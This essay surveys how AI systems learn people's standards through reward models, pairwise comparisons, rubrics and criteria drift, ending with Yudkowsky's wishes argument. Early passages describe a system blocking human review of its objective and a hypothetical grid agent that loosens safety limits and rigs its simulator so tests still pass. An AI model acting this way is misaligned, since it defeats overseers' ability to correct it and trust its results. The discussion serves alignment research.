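Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the person sees the whole state at each review. Real designers see only part of it. A recommender's designers might watch the number of comments and take it as a sign of well-being, when in fact people are arguing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines when a system could still work out a person's true values from such feedback, given a model of what the person believes is happening. The system can do this if any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also assign the same value to its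 actual behaviour. If they assign different values, the system cannot learn which set is right from more feedback of the same kind.

Checking enough of a system's qualities becomes harder as it uses more tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to check, and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the system passes results correctly from one to the other. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. These percentages treat all qualities as equally important, so a team that checks the most important ones first would do better than they suggest.

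The person must also judge what she sees correctly, which she can't always do. In the model, the system can rebuild anything it has given up. But if the arguments drive real users away for good, a better proxy won't bring them back.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the system must not hinder the person's ability to revise the proxy, but their model assumes it won't. When all attributes are at 5, the proxy is at 10, and it would reach 14.1 if nobody intervened. A system that planned ahead to maximise its current proxy would therefore score higher by preventing the review. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its designers could still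 revise the objective, but they would see no reason to from the test results. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents will move from exploiting gaps in an evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself, though they support this with only a partial analysis.

### Experiments with repeated revision

Developers already revise learned objectives in rounds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it assigns, but the outputs get better by people's preferences only for a while and then often get worse. This happens partly because training produces outputs unlike the ones people compared when developers built the reward model. Developers can respond by collecting comparisons of the new outputs and retraining the reward model.

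Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on small language models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some remained after the fourth. Retraining the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

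The starting point for each round of training also mattered. Restarting from the original language model was reliable but limited how far training could go. When the researchers instead continued from the model trained in earlier rounds, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Revising the objective therefore doesn't necessarily repair a model that has already learned from the faulty one.

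Designers can also repair a faulty reward function they wrote by hand. Rewarding self-driving cars for their average speed, for example, can lead them to block motorway on-ramps so that other traffic doesn't slow them down. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on the faulty reward and compare its behaviour with that of an acceptable, though not ideal, reference system. From preferences between the two systems' behaviour, they learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the original function scored too highly. They add the correction to the original function and repeat the process. On several tasks used to study faulty rewards, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch.

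The repair takes little work when the original function is wrong in only a few situations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a limit on the total reward a variant of their method loses while learning, but the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It therefore applies if the designer gave blocked on-ramps the wrong weight, but not if the designer's data don't record on-ramps at all.

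In both sets of experiments, a fixed formula or model supplied the preferences, so the judge's standard never changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the person a fixed utility function that is merely too long to communicate, and they leave uncertainty about her preferences to future work. Their results therefore apply to Ruth if she already has a standard for pace, even one she can't put into words. If she hasn't yet formed one, the revisions have no fixed utility to approach.

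## What can judging outputs convey that a description cannot?

Ruth may recognise a rushed day whenever she sees one but be unable to say what makes it rushed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this was ordinary. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His first example was the human face. People can recognise a friend among thousands of strangers but usually can't say how.

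Polanyi's explanation is that we attend from the features to the face. We rely on the eyes, nose and mouth to recognize someone, but our attention is on the person, so we have trouble listing the features. Ruth likewise forms an impression of a day's pace from the tram rides, the hills and the length of lunch. If someone asks her about pace, she may mention only what is easy to notice, such as the number of stops.

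Polanyi also described how the police got around this difficulty by showing witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witnesses picked the ones that matched, and the police put these together into a reasonable likeness. By choosing, the witnesses communicated much that they couldn't have described. But they still couldn't say how they matched a picture to their memory, so the police learned what the face looked like but not how the witnesses recognised it.

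The architect Christopher Alexander thought it "almost impossible to characterize a house which fits its context", but very easy to name the things that stop a house from fitting, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean or having nowhere to park. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) quotes the passage.

Alexander explained the difference using the example of matching a button. People go through a box of buttons and reject each one that is too large or too dark, or has too many holes, until they find one with no visible mismatch. A full description of the right button would also have to cover its stiffness, its weight and even its electric charge. Nobody mentions these, because no button in the box is likely to fail on them. People judging outputs can therefore point out the faults that occur without having to anticipate every possible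 one, as a full description would require.

Alexander wanted designers to list the possible misfits before they chose a form. Steadman, repeating an argument from his book *The Evolution of Designs* (1979), objects that designers can imagine a misfit only if they have a reasonably clear idea of the form. If he is right, there is more reason to show people actual outputs. Ruth, for example, thought of "too full" when she had a full week in front of her.

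### Learning from comparisons

A system can learn from what people recognise even if they never describe it. In training on human feedback, developers record which of two outputs a person prefers and fit a reward model to these choices. They then train the system to score well on the reward model, and repeat the cycle with new outputs.

To fit the reward model, they need a rule that connects its scores to people's choices. If r_A and r_B are the scores of outputs A and B, the standard rule is

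P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings work on the same principle. If the two scores are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking each output. If A scores one point higher, the person has a 73% chance of picking A, and if A scores three points higher, the chance is 95%.

Suppose the reward model gives plan A a score of 2 and plan B a score of 3, but Ruth picks A. The formula gives her choice a probability of only 27%, so the training algorithm adjusts the model to score A higher and B lower. It fits the model to all the recorded choices together, making them as probable as it can. Because the model computes each score from the plan's content, these adjustments also change its scores for similar plans that nobody has compared.

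In the best-known early demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. These choices were used to train a reward model, and the robot kept practising with the latest version of it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

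The experiment shows that these 900 comparisons were enough to teach the backflip. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show how well an outsider would have done. It also doesn't show that a backflip is impossible to specify. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used a hand-written reward function, which it credits to Christiano and colleagues, that rewarded the robot more for completing more backflips in a given time.

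In most of the other tests, outside contractors did the judging. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons by people trained the system nearly as well as the true reward function did. With a robot called Ant, people's choices worked better than error-free choices computed from the true reward. The likely reason is that the researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, so a short specification improved the evaluations.

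The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, using computed choices in place of people's, training often went badly. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons didn't cover what the system did later.

Developers have since applied the method to language models, including InstructGPT and the early Claude models. Lambert calls the formula the backbone of reward modelling and says that almost everyone trains on pairs of answers marked "chosen" and "rejected". Collecting these pairs has become an industry, and he describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which much of the first batches is thrown out while the buyer and the supplier work out what they want. Few developers release both their human comparisons and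 their collection methods, so outsiders can't easily check whether a finished model reflects what the annotators were asked to reward.

### What a comparison costs

Suppose Ruth's standard consists of twenty yes-or-no requirements, such as whether dinner must include a vegetarian option and whether the hotel must have a lift. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A choice between two plans has two possible results, so it conveys at most one bit of information, which at best eliminates half of the remaining combinations. Even if Ruth never made a mistake and every pair were chosen perfectly, the system would need at least 20 comparisons to identify her standard.

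Real choices are less reliable. If an answer is right with probability p, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. When one plan leads by a single point, p is 0.731 and the comparison carries about 0.16 bit. The minimum then rises to 20 ÷ 0.16 = 125 comparisons. Obvious choices carry more, but people make slips even with those. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which means that the better output wins at most 95% of the time. At that rate a comparison carries about 0.71 bit, and the minimum is 28.

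These minimums are optimistic because reaching them requires every pair to divide the remaining possibilities evenly. Christiano and colleagues tried to find informative pairs by training several reward models and showing people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The time per comparison also varies. A contractor who needs five seconds to compare a pair of robot clips could finish 125 pairs in about ten minutes. If Ruth needs two minutes to read and compare two travel plans, 125 pairs would take her more than four hours.

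Ruth could write twenty sentences in a few minutes. "A vegetarian option at every dinner" settles one requirement for every plan the system might make, because the system already knows what the words mean. Describing a requirement is therefore quicker whenever Ruth can put it into words. Comparisons are worth the effort for the requirements she can't put into words, and she will need fewer of them if she states the rest first. If she states fifteen of the requirements, the minimum number of comparisons for the other five falls to about 31.

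Good guesses also reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the system can already predict each of the twenty answers with 90% confidence, the answers contain only 9.4 bits in total. At 0.16 bit per comparison, learning them takes at least about 59 comparisons.

### What a bare choice leaves out

Suppose Ruth prefers plan B to plan A. Plan B has fewer sights, but it also has a cheaper hotel and a shorter write-up, and we can't tell from her choice which difference mattered to her. Lambert points out that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's culture and the effects of the interface into a single number. If slower plans tend to have shorter write-ups in Ruth's comparisons, the model may learn to reward brevity. More comparisons will correct this only if pace and length vary separately in some of them, for example if Ruth compares a slow plan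 that has a long write-up with a fast plan that has a short one.

Even if the system correctly infers that the number of sights was the reason, it still has to determine when the preference applies. Ruth may want slow days on every holiday, or only with her father, or only in cities with steep hills. She could settle this in a few words ("when I'm travelling with Dad"). To learn it from her choices alone, the system would need comparisons from holidays with and without him.

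A choice is also relative. Ruth may prefer plan B to plan A and refuse to go on either. Adding ten points to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the scores can rank her plans but can't show which are good enough to book.

The formula can also score a weak preference as a strong one if the person's choices are consistent. Suppose two plans are identical except that one costs €1 less. Ruth will pick the cheaper one every time, though she hardly cares about the euro, and the formula can account for that consistency only with a large gap between the scores. A graded scale, such as the eight-point one that Anthropic used, partly records how strong a preference is, but Lambert says that most developers reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for training.

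For some sets of choices, no scores will do. Ruth might prefer A to B because of the price, B to C because of the pace, and C to A because of the hotels. A would then have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Lambert says that preferences can become circular in this way when the options are complex, and that they also depend on how the options are presented. (They may also change during the grading.)

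People can supply some of the missing reasons by marking the good and bad parts of an answer or by writing a critique. Lambert says developers don't often use this feedback extensively, because it is harder to collect.

### Rubrics learned from comments

Many professionals already write this kind of feedback. A margin comment on a draft gives a reason tied to a particular passage, but it doesn't identify which other passages deserve the same comment. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (May 2026), Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues tried to recover the general criteria behind such comments.

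In their method, a language model reads a collection of comments and writes a first rubric. For each criterion, it gives examples and specifies when the criterion applies, what concern to raise and where it stops applying. A model then uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about each passage in that collection, noting which criteria it relied on. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. Where the prediction and comment differ, a model revises the criteria involved, for instance by splitting one that is too broad. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best on a separate set of comments and test it on documents not used earlier.

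The first rubric for one reviewer's comments on research proposals had five criteria, such as avoiding marketing language and giving enough detail about methods. The final rubric had nine. One of the new criteria was that literature reviews should compare papers, not just list them, and another covered things the reviewer praised.

Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. Most of the improvement came from writing the criteria down at all. The refined rubrics also helped a model revise poor drafts in six specialist fields. After three rounds, the drafts met 4.30 more of the fields' reference criteria than before, compared with 3.41 more without a rubric.

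Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviewers, and the gains were small. The score on research proposals rose from 3.00 to 3.42, which is less than the typical variation between runs without a rubric. On essays it rose from 7.98 to 8.71, but just showing the model three similar past comments raised it to 8.39. In the other seven, a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics. Those tests show that the method can recover criteria someone had already put into words, so they reveal little about tacit standards.

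The rubric seems to have missed much of the reviewer's judgement. The predictions scored 3.42 out of 10, which means they usually missed what the reviewer had said, although a passage can deserve several comments and the reviewer may have chosen a different one. The researchers also told the model which passages to comment on, so the rubric didn't have to capture why the reviewer commented on one sentence and not another. Polanyi would expect that part of the skill to be the hardest to express. In the six fields with reference rubrics, the refined rubrics included more of the important criteria but also a few more unsuitable ones. A language model did all the scoring, and Yoshida and colleagues say that its agreement with people needs further checking.

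### Rubrics revised during training

A rubric can also become less useful as a system improves. In one common training method, the system writes several answers to the same request, and the algorithm rewards each according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. If every answer gets full marks on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on training.

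*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) replaces such criteria while training a small language model to write video scripts, eight at a time. When all eight scripts got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 looked for remaining differences in quality and wrote a replacement. Each revision replaced at most three criteria and left the rest unchanged. In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the request asked for, so the new criterion tested whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script scored zero on it because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

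Replacement criteria that targeted flaws raised the average quality score to 75.80 out of 100, 3.82 points higher than when training with fixed rubrics. Those that described a desirable quality gained only 1.98 points. Tian and colleagues suggest that a criterion aimed at a flaw leaves the writer free to fix it in different ways. The result fits Alexander's remark about misfit, although here a model found the flaws.

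Revising a rubric does not always improve it. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier revision methods to the same task, and both scored lower than fixed rubrics. The replacement rubrics their own method produced failed to separate the scripts in about a fifth of cases. Of 846 successful replacements that they followed into the next round of training, 207 again gave every script full marks.

The replaced criteria may still matter to the person who wanted the script, but the system is no longer rewarded for meeting them. This did little harm here because later scripts still largely met the old requirements, though longer training might do more. People had no part in the revisions. GPT-5.4 wrote both the original criteria and the replacements, and it gave the final scores, so its biases may have inflated the gain. The best evidence against this is a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts by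 five doctoral students. The majority favoured the revised method in 38 pairs and the fixed rubrics in 13. This supports the claim that the scripts improved, but it doesn't show that the new criteria match what the students were judging by.

### How rubrics go wrong

Rubrics can have faults whether people or models write them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these faults into nine kinds. The invented examples below come from a rubric that Ruth might write for her travel plans.

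| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The days feel pleasant" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The restaurants are good", with nothing to check this against |
| Several criteria in one | "The hotels are quiet, cheap and close to a station" |
| Missing criteria | No line about pace |
| Misalignment | "The plan explains the history of Portugal" |
| Rigidity | "The day at the sea is in Cascais", when other beaches would do |
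| Redundancy | "Costs under €2,000" and "stays within a €2,000 budget" |
| Hackability | "The plan mentions rest", which the word alone would satisfy |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Ten points for a map and one for vegetarian dinners |

To test whether these faults can be detected, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and deliberately damaged them in 720 ways. A simple statistical model used 17 measurements of a rubric's content and was right 75.0% of the time about which of eight faults they had introduced. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound. The comparison favours the statistical model because it worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its original. The language model never saw the originals, and someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have an undamaged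 version either.

The experts' own rubrics may also have the ninth fault, bad weighting. In 10 of the 48 that Aich and colleagues could assess, the rubrics tended to give more points to criteria that GPT-5.5, playing a panel of five experts, rated as less essential. This shows only that the human experts' weights differed from a language model's ratings, and the experts may have been right.

Even with sensible weights, an answer can fail in an important way and lose few marks. If Ruth's rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, a plan that fails only on the vegetarian dinners still gets 95% of the marks. Under the human-written rubrics, an answer that failed one criterion the panel considered essential but met all the others could also keep, on average, as much as 95% of the score.

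Bad weighting is hard to notice by reading a rubric, because each line may be reasonable. When Aich and colleagues shifted points between criteria without changing the wording, 16 of their 17 measurements didn't change. Ruth would have a better chance of noticing if she kept her earlier comparisons and scored the same plans with the rubric. If a plan she turned down scores higher than the one she chose, either the weights are wrong or the rubric is missing something she cares about.

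## Do people's standards change as they look at outputs?

A mismatch between Ruth's rubric and her earlier choices could also mean that she has changed her mind. After reading thirty plans, she may have different standards than she had for the first three. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" for such changes in *Who Validates the Validators?*, which tested a tool that used people's verdicts to choose its automatic checks.

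### The EvalGen study

Developers often have one language model grade another's outputs, because there are too many for a person to read. The grading model makes mistakes too, so a person still has to check it. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen to make that checking easier. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests grading criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a grading model. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

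Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt instructed the model to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as people or companies, and describe each in a sentence, but not to extract hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched the task to judging the tweets' sentiment.

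Six participants had EvalGen suggest criteria straight away, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. The other two graded between five and ten outputs first. Participants typically deleted some suggestions, added one or two criteria of their own, and graded more outputs. Some stopped after ten, while others kept going for up to ten minutes. One participant who had started with criteria said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another, who had started by grading, said grading first brought out rules that weren't in the prompt.

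Criteria drift took two forms. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun and marked any output with an exception as bad. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

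Some outputs copied a hashtag from the tweet, while others gave only the name inside it, such as "Nike" for "#Nike". One participant noticed the inconsistency and had to reconsider whether the name alone was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, and a third wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, a program that looked for the # character, but its results matched only the third participant's grades.

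Another participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to be consistent with earlier grades. Such grades would lead EvalGen to learn a rule that its user no longer believed in. Several participants went back and changed old grades instead. When the researchers asked whether the chosen checks matched their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

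They conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs, because people need criteria to grade but discover some of those criteria only by grading. They also doubt that a longer session would have settled the criteria, since participants had adapted them to one model's outputs and could revise them again for a new model or prompt. They compare this to a court, which keeps hearing cases that its earlier decisions didn't cover.

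### What nine participants can show

The study shows that criteria drift happens, even among experienced people on a task that looks simple, but it can't show how common the drift is. Even if the nine participants had been a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 21% to 86%. In fact, they were volunteers who had answered a Twitter post about this problem.

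The study had no comparison group that spent the same time thinking about criteria without seeing outputs, so some of the changes may have come from thinking alone. GPT-4 also suggested many of the criteria, and people probably give up a rule they accepted from a list more readily than one they brought with them. The study shows only that these participants hadn't completed their criteria in advance, which is not enough to support the claim that nobody can.

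A change in someone's criteria isn't always a change in their standards. A participant who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output might have rejected the same output had they seen it an hour earlier. In that case, they already held the standard and only added it to their list.

The hashtag case is better evidence of an unformed standard. Like Hart's rule-makers faced with a toy car, the participant had a rule but had never considered the question it now raised. The proper-noun case is the clearest change of standard, because the two participants now wanted to accept outputs they had rejected earlier. It also looks least like an improvement. They may have learned that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may have lowered their expectations to what the model could do.

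### Learning or overfitting?

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* that people whose criteria drift may be fitting them too closely to the few outputs they have seen. A machine-learning model overfits in a similar way when it matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. If Ruth sees three plans that all begin with a museum, she might write "no museums in the morning", though she would happily visit one on a wet morning.

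Their study involved five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had received help from such professionals. Each participant read a request, such as one for dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different language models and revised their criteria or added new ones. They did this for three requests in their field.

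The answers drew the experts' attention to presentation. Before seeing any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote or revised an average of 1.4 and 4.2 criteria on these subjects. Criteria about asking the client follow-up questions went the other way, from 2.6 beforehand to 0.6 new or revised ones afterwards. (The lower figure doesn't mean that the dietitians abandoned their earlier criteria.)

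Some additions seem to apply an existing standard to a new case. One dietitian, whose criteria also ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other additions turned a feature of the answer on the screen into a requirement. When an answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should state right away whether a product is an ideal choice. Five language models given the same exercise also based their new criteria on features of the answers. It is hard to see the models as discovering a personal taste, which makes it more plausible that some of the people were also reacting to whatever they saw.

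Szymanski and colleagues didn't test either set of criteria on new outputs, so their study doesn't show how much of the change was learning. To test this, an experiment could have people write criteria, grade a first batch of outputs, and revise the criteria. A week later, the same people would give overall verdicts on a new batch and regrade the first one without seeing their old grades. Independent graders would then apply both lists of criteria to both batches.

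Suppose the original list predicts 65% of a person's verdicts on either batch, and the revised list predicts 85% on the first. If the revised list also predicts 80% on the fresh batch, the person has learned something general. If it predicts only 62%, they have overfitted. Researchers should also give people different first batches at random, to find out whether the starting point has a lasting effect. The likely results depend on what the grading did:

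| What the grading did | Revised list on fresh outputs | First batch regraded a week later | People who started with different batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an existing standard into words | Predicts better than the original | Mostly the same verdicts | No lasting difference |
| Formed a new standard | Predicts better than the original | Early verdicts change, late ones hold | May differ permanently |
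| Overfitted the criteria | Predicts no better, or worse | Verdicts drift back | Differ at first, then less |

Another group should spend the same time reconsidering their criteria without seeing outputs. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether people's criteria changed because they graded outputs or because they reconsidered them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also find that people revise their criteria, but none ran this experiment. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 IBM employees wrote criteria for an AI judge and could change them after seeing its verdicts. They evaluated summaries, invitations to an office party, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. When they scored outputs one at a time, the most common change was to make a definition more specific (37%). One person first asked for an "inclusive" email and later specified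 words such as "holiday" and "festive".

Many of these changes may have been attempts to get the AI judge to apply the criteria as intended. One participant added an instruction to review each article on its own and ignore the others, which concerns how the judge should work, not what makes a good summary. In 18% of cases, people switched to a different judging model. Participants also made a modest number of revisions. They ran 131 evaluations across 90 tasks, which leaves only 41 repeats if they evaluated every task at least once.

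In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested a system that helps people write a rubric, apply it to a piece of writing, and then return to the rubric. Six people used the whole cycle and went back to revise an average of 1.9 times before they were satisfied. One saw that the system was also correcting grammar under their criterion for organisation, so they narrowed it to structure. Another said that writing and using the rubric "helps me continually clarify exactly what aspects I want to evaluate".

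These remarks fit criteria drift, but the study had no comparison group, and the system also gave people advice on improving their rubrics. The narrowed criterion looks more like a correction to its wording than a change of mind. Revising also took effort. One participant compared judging the rubric and the essay at once to having their brain split in two.

Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people wrote rubrics from scratch. A language model scored the rubrics out of 100 for qualities such as clear differences between levels. The average was 86.3 for people who could ask the system to explain its scores and show them a better version, 79.7 for those who saw only scores on a fixed rubric for judging rubrics, and 78.4 for those who got general comments. These scores show that feedback helps people write better-constructed rubrics, but they don't show that the rubrics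 came closer to what people wanted.

The largest of the newer studies found that people's standards may have changed before they had seen any outputs. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed of posts they would like to read. They then randomly assigned half to an interview with a language model about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The other half wrote a second description with a list of things to consider. Each person then rated 20 real posts from the feed built on their first description and 20 from the feed built on their second.

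Among the people the model interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed, 29% preferred the original, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the new feed and 50% in the original. Among people who had written a second description, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the original.

Much of the gain seems to have come from drawing out requirements that participants hadn't stated. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which region that was. Another asked for sports news without naming any sports, and the first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant listed American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Both could answer without forming a new standard.

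The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Everyone wrote their first description before the random assignment, so the original feeds should have been about equally good in both groups. But people who hadn't been interviewed had 1.36 times the odds of giving an original post a higher rating. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview questions made people think harder about what they wanted.

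The interviewed group gave lower ratings to both feeds, and it seems more likely that they judged more strictly than that the original posts looked worse next to those from an improved feed. That comparison should have made the new posts look better. The longer procedure may also have tired them. To remove the comparison, researchers could have some people rate only the original feed after an interview.

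Hypothetical questions can also lead people to commit to preferences that don't suit the real outputs, just as a small batch can lead them to criteria that suit only that batch. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive. Others got irrelevant posts because the interviewer had collected detailed wishes without knowing which posts existed. One participant wanted Star Wars posts but found more of them in the original feed than in the interview feed.

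### Do people have preferences before someone asks?

Psychologists debated this question long before language models existed. In *Value Elicitation* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff described two extreme assumptions about people who answer questions about their values. One is that they already have a view on whatever the researcher asks, so the researcher only has to word the question properly. The other is that they have a few basic values and must work out from these what they think about anything specific, so the wording can influence their answer by influencing how they work it out. Fischhoff thought many cases lie in between.

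Much of the evidence in Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) concerns pairs of bets, in which one bet offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one, and no single ranking of the bets is consistent with both answers. People seem to give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price.

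Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed that an irrelevant number can shift how much people will pay for things while leaving their prices sensible relative to each other. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of the students offered more for the better of two wines.

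Hearing an example did not remove the effect. In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would hear it again for a set amount, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then named their own price. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

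If standards work this way, Ruth could give the same verdicts a week apart even though her standard came from the first plan she saw. The experiment on learning and overfitting therefore needs different first batches as well as a delayed regrading. Her rankings may be more stable than her cut-off. She may reliably prefer three sights a day to six, while the point at which a day becomes "too full" depends on the plans she has been reading. The proper-noun case fits this pattern, since those participants may still have preferred outputs with more proper nouns when they relaxed their requirement from all to most.

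Other researchers dispute how far these findings extend. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found that an arbitrary starting price had only very weak effects on common goods and none on simple lotteries. Simonson (2008), in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?*, objected that some preferences exist before people encounter what they prefer. Someone can have a lasting disposition to like a certain firmness of pillow but learn this only by lying on one. On this view, a person who reacts strongly to a first draft may be discovering a preference rather than constructing one.

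Many preferences are also stable. A lifelong vegetarian won't start wanting meat because of the order in which Ruth's plans list the restaurants. The experiments that produce the largest shifts tend to use unfamiliar goods, unusual scales or difficult trade-offs, so we can learn little from them about choices people have made hundreds of times. They do show that some answers depend on how someone asks, but they don't settle whether some aims form only through interaction.

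### Where to expect stable and unformed standards

Fischhoff listed conditions under which people are likely to have settled values. It helps if the topic is familiar, if they have experienced the consequences, and if they have had reason and opportunity to think about it. It also helps if they have few consequences to weigh and these don't bring their values into conflict.

By these conditions, people should have fairly stable standards for routine work whose results they have experienced, such as a monthly report in a fixed format or a translation that must use a company's established terms. For example, one of the dietitians could specify before seeing any answers that a recommended cereal should have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. The dietitians drew on professional guidelines and years of practice with clients. They had no comparable experience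 with how a language model lays out its answers, which may be why they wrote about formatting only after seeing some.

People are more likely to have unformed standards when they start a new kind of project, work in an unfamiliar style, or have to trade off things they have never compared. Ruth's first trip with her father as an adult involves all three. Standards can also be unformed for short or simple tasks. The EvalGen participants were working with single tweets, but their standards were unformed because they had probably never needed to decide whether "Nike" counts as a hashtag. Experienced people can change their standards too. Shankar and colleagues cite research on instructors, who often update their rubrics when they see common errors in students' work.

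Most tasks involve some standards that are unlikely to change as people look at outputs and some that may. Ruth has booked many holidays within a budget and has eaten vegetarian dinners for years, so reading thirty plans is unlikely to change her mind about either, but it could change what she means by a full day.

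## Could good enough prediction replace the interaction?

If reading thirty plans would change what Ruth means by a full day, a system that knew her well enough might foresee the change and show her the final plan first. She wouldn't have to read all thirty, and nobody would have to write a longer list or collect comparisons.

### The case for yes

Language models already supply much of what people leave out of a request. In the prompt study by Yang and colleagues, the models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this sort of ability bears on the old AI safety problem of how to write down a function that scores outcomes as people would.

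In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with an imaginary device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he tells the device to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

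Barnett observed that GPT-4 gives sensible answers when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, and he thought its judgement was approaching an average person's. Developers might therefore ask a model instead of writing the function by hand. His argument requires the model to answer honestly when asked, because a system that understood people's values but gave false answers or none could not serve as the function.

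Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted a very capable AI could predict people's verdicts. In a preface added in 2024, he says the essay is about how much an AI's goals must contain, not about what it can predict. A system could correctly predict that a man doesn't want his mother blown up, and still blow her up if its objective rewards moving her far away. Another critic remarked that a short program could also phone a stranger and ask what is good, but that this wouldn't make a powerful system safe.

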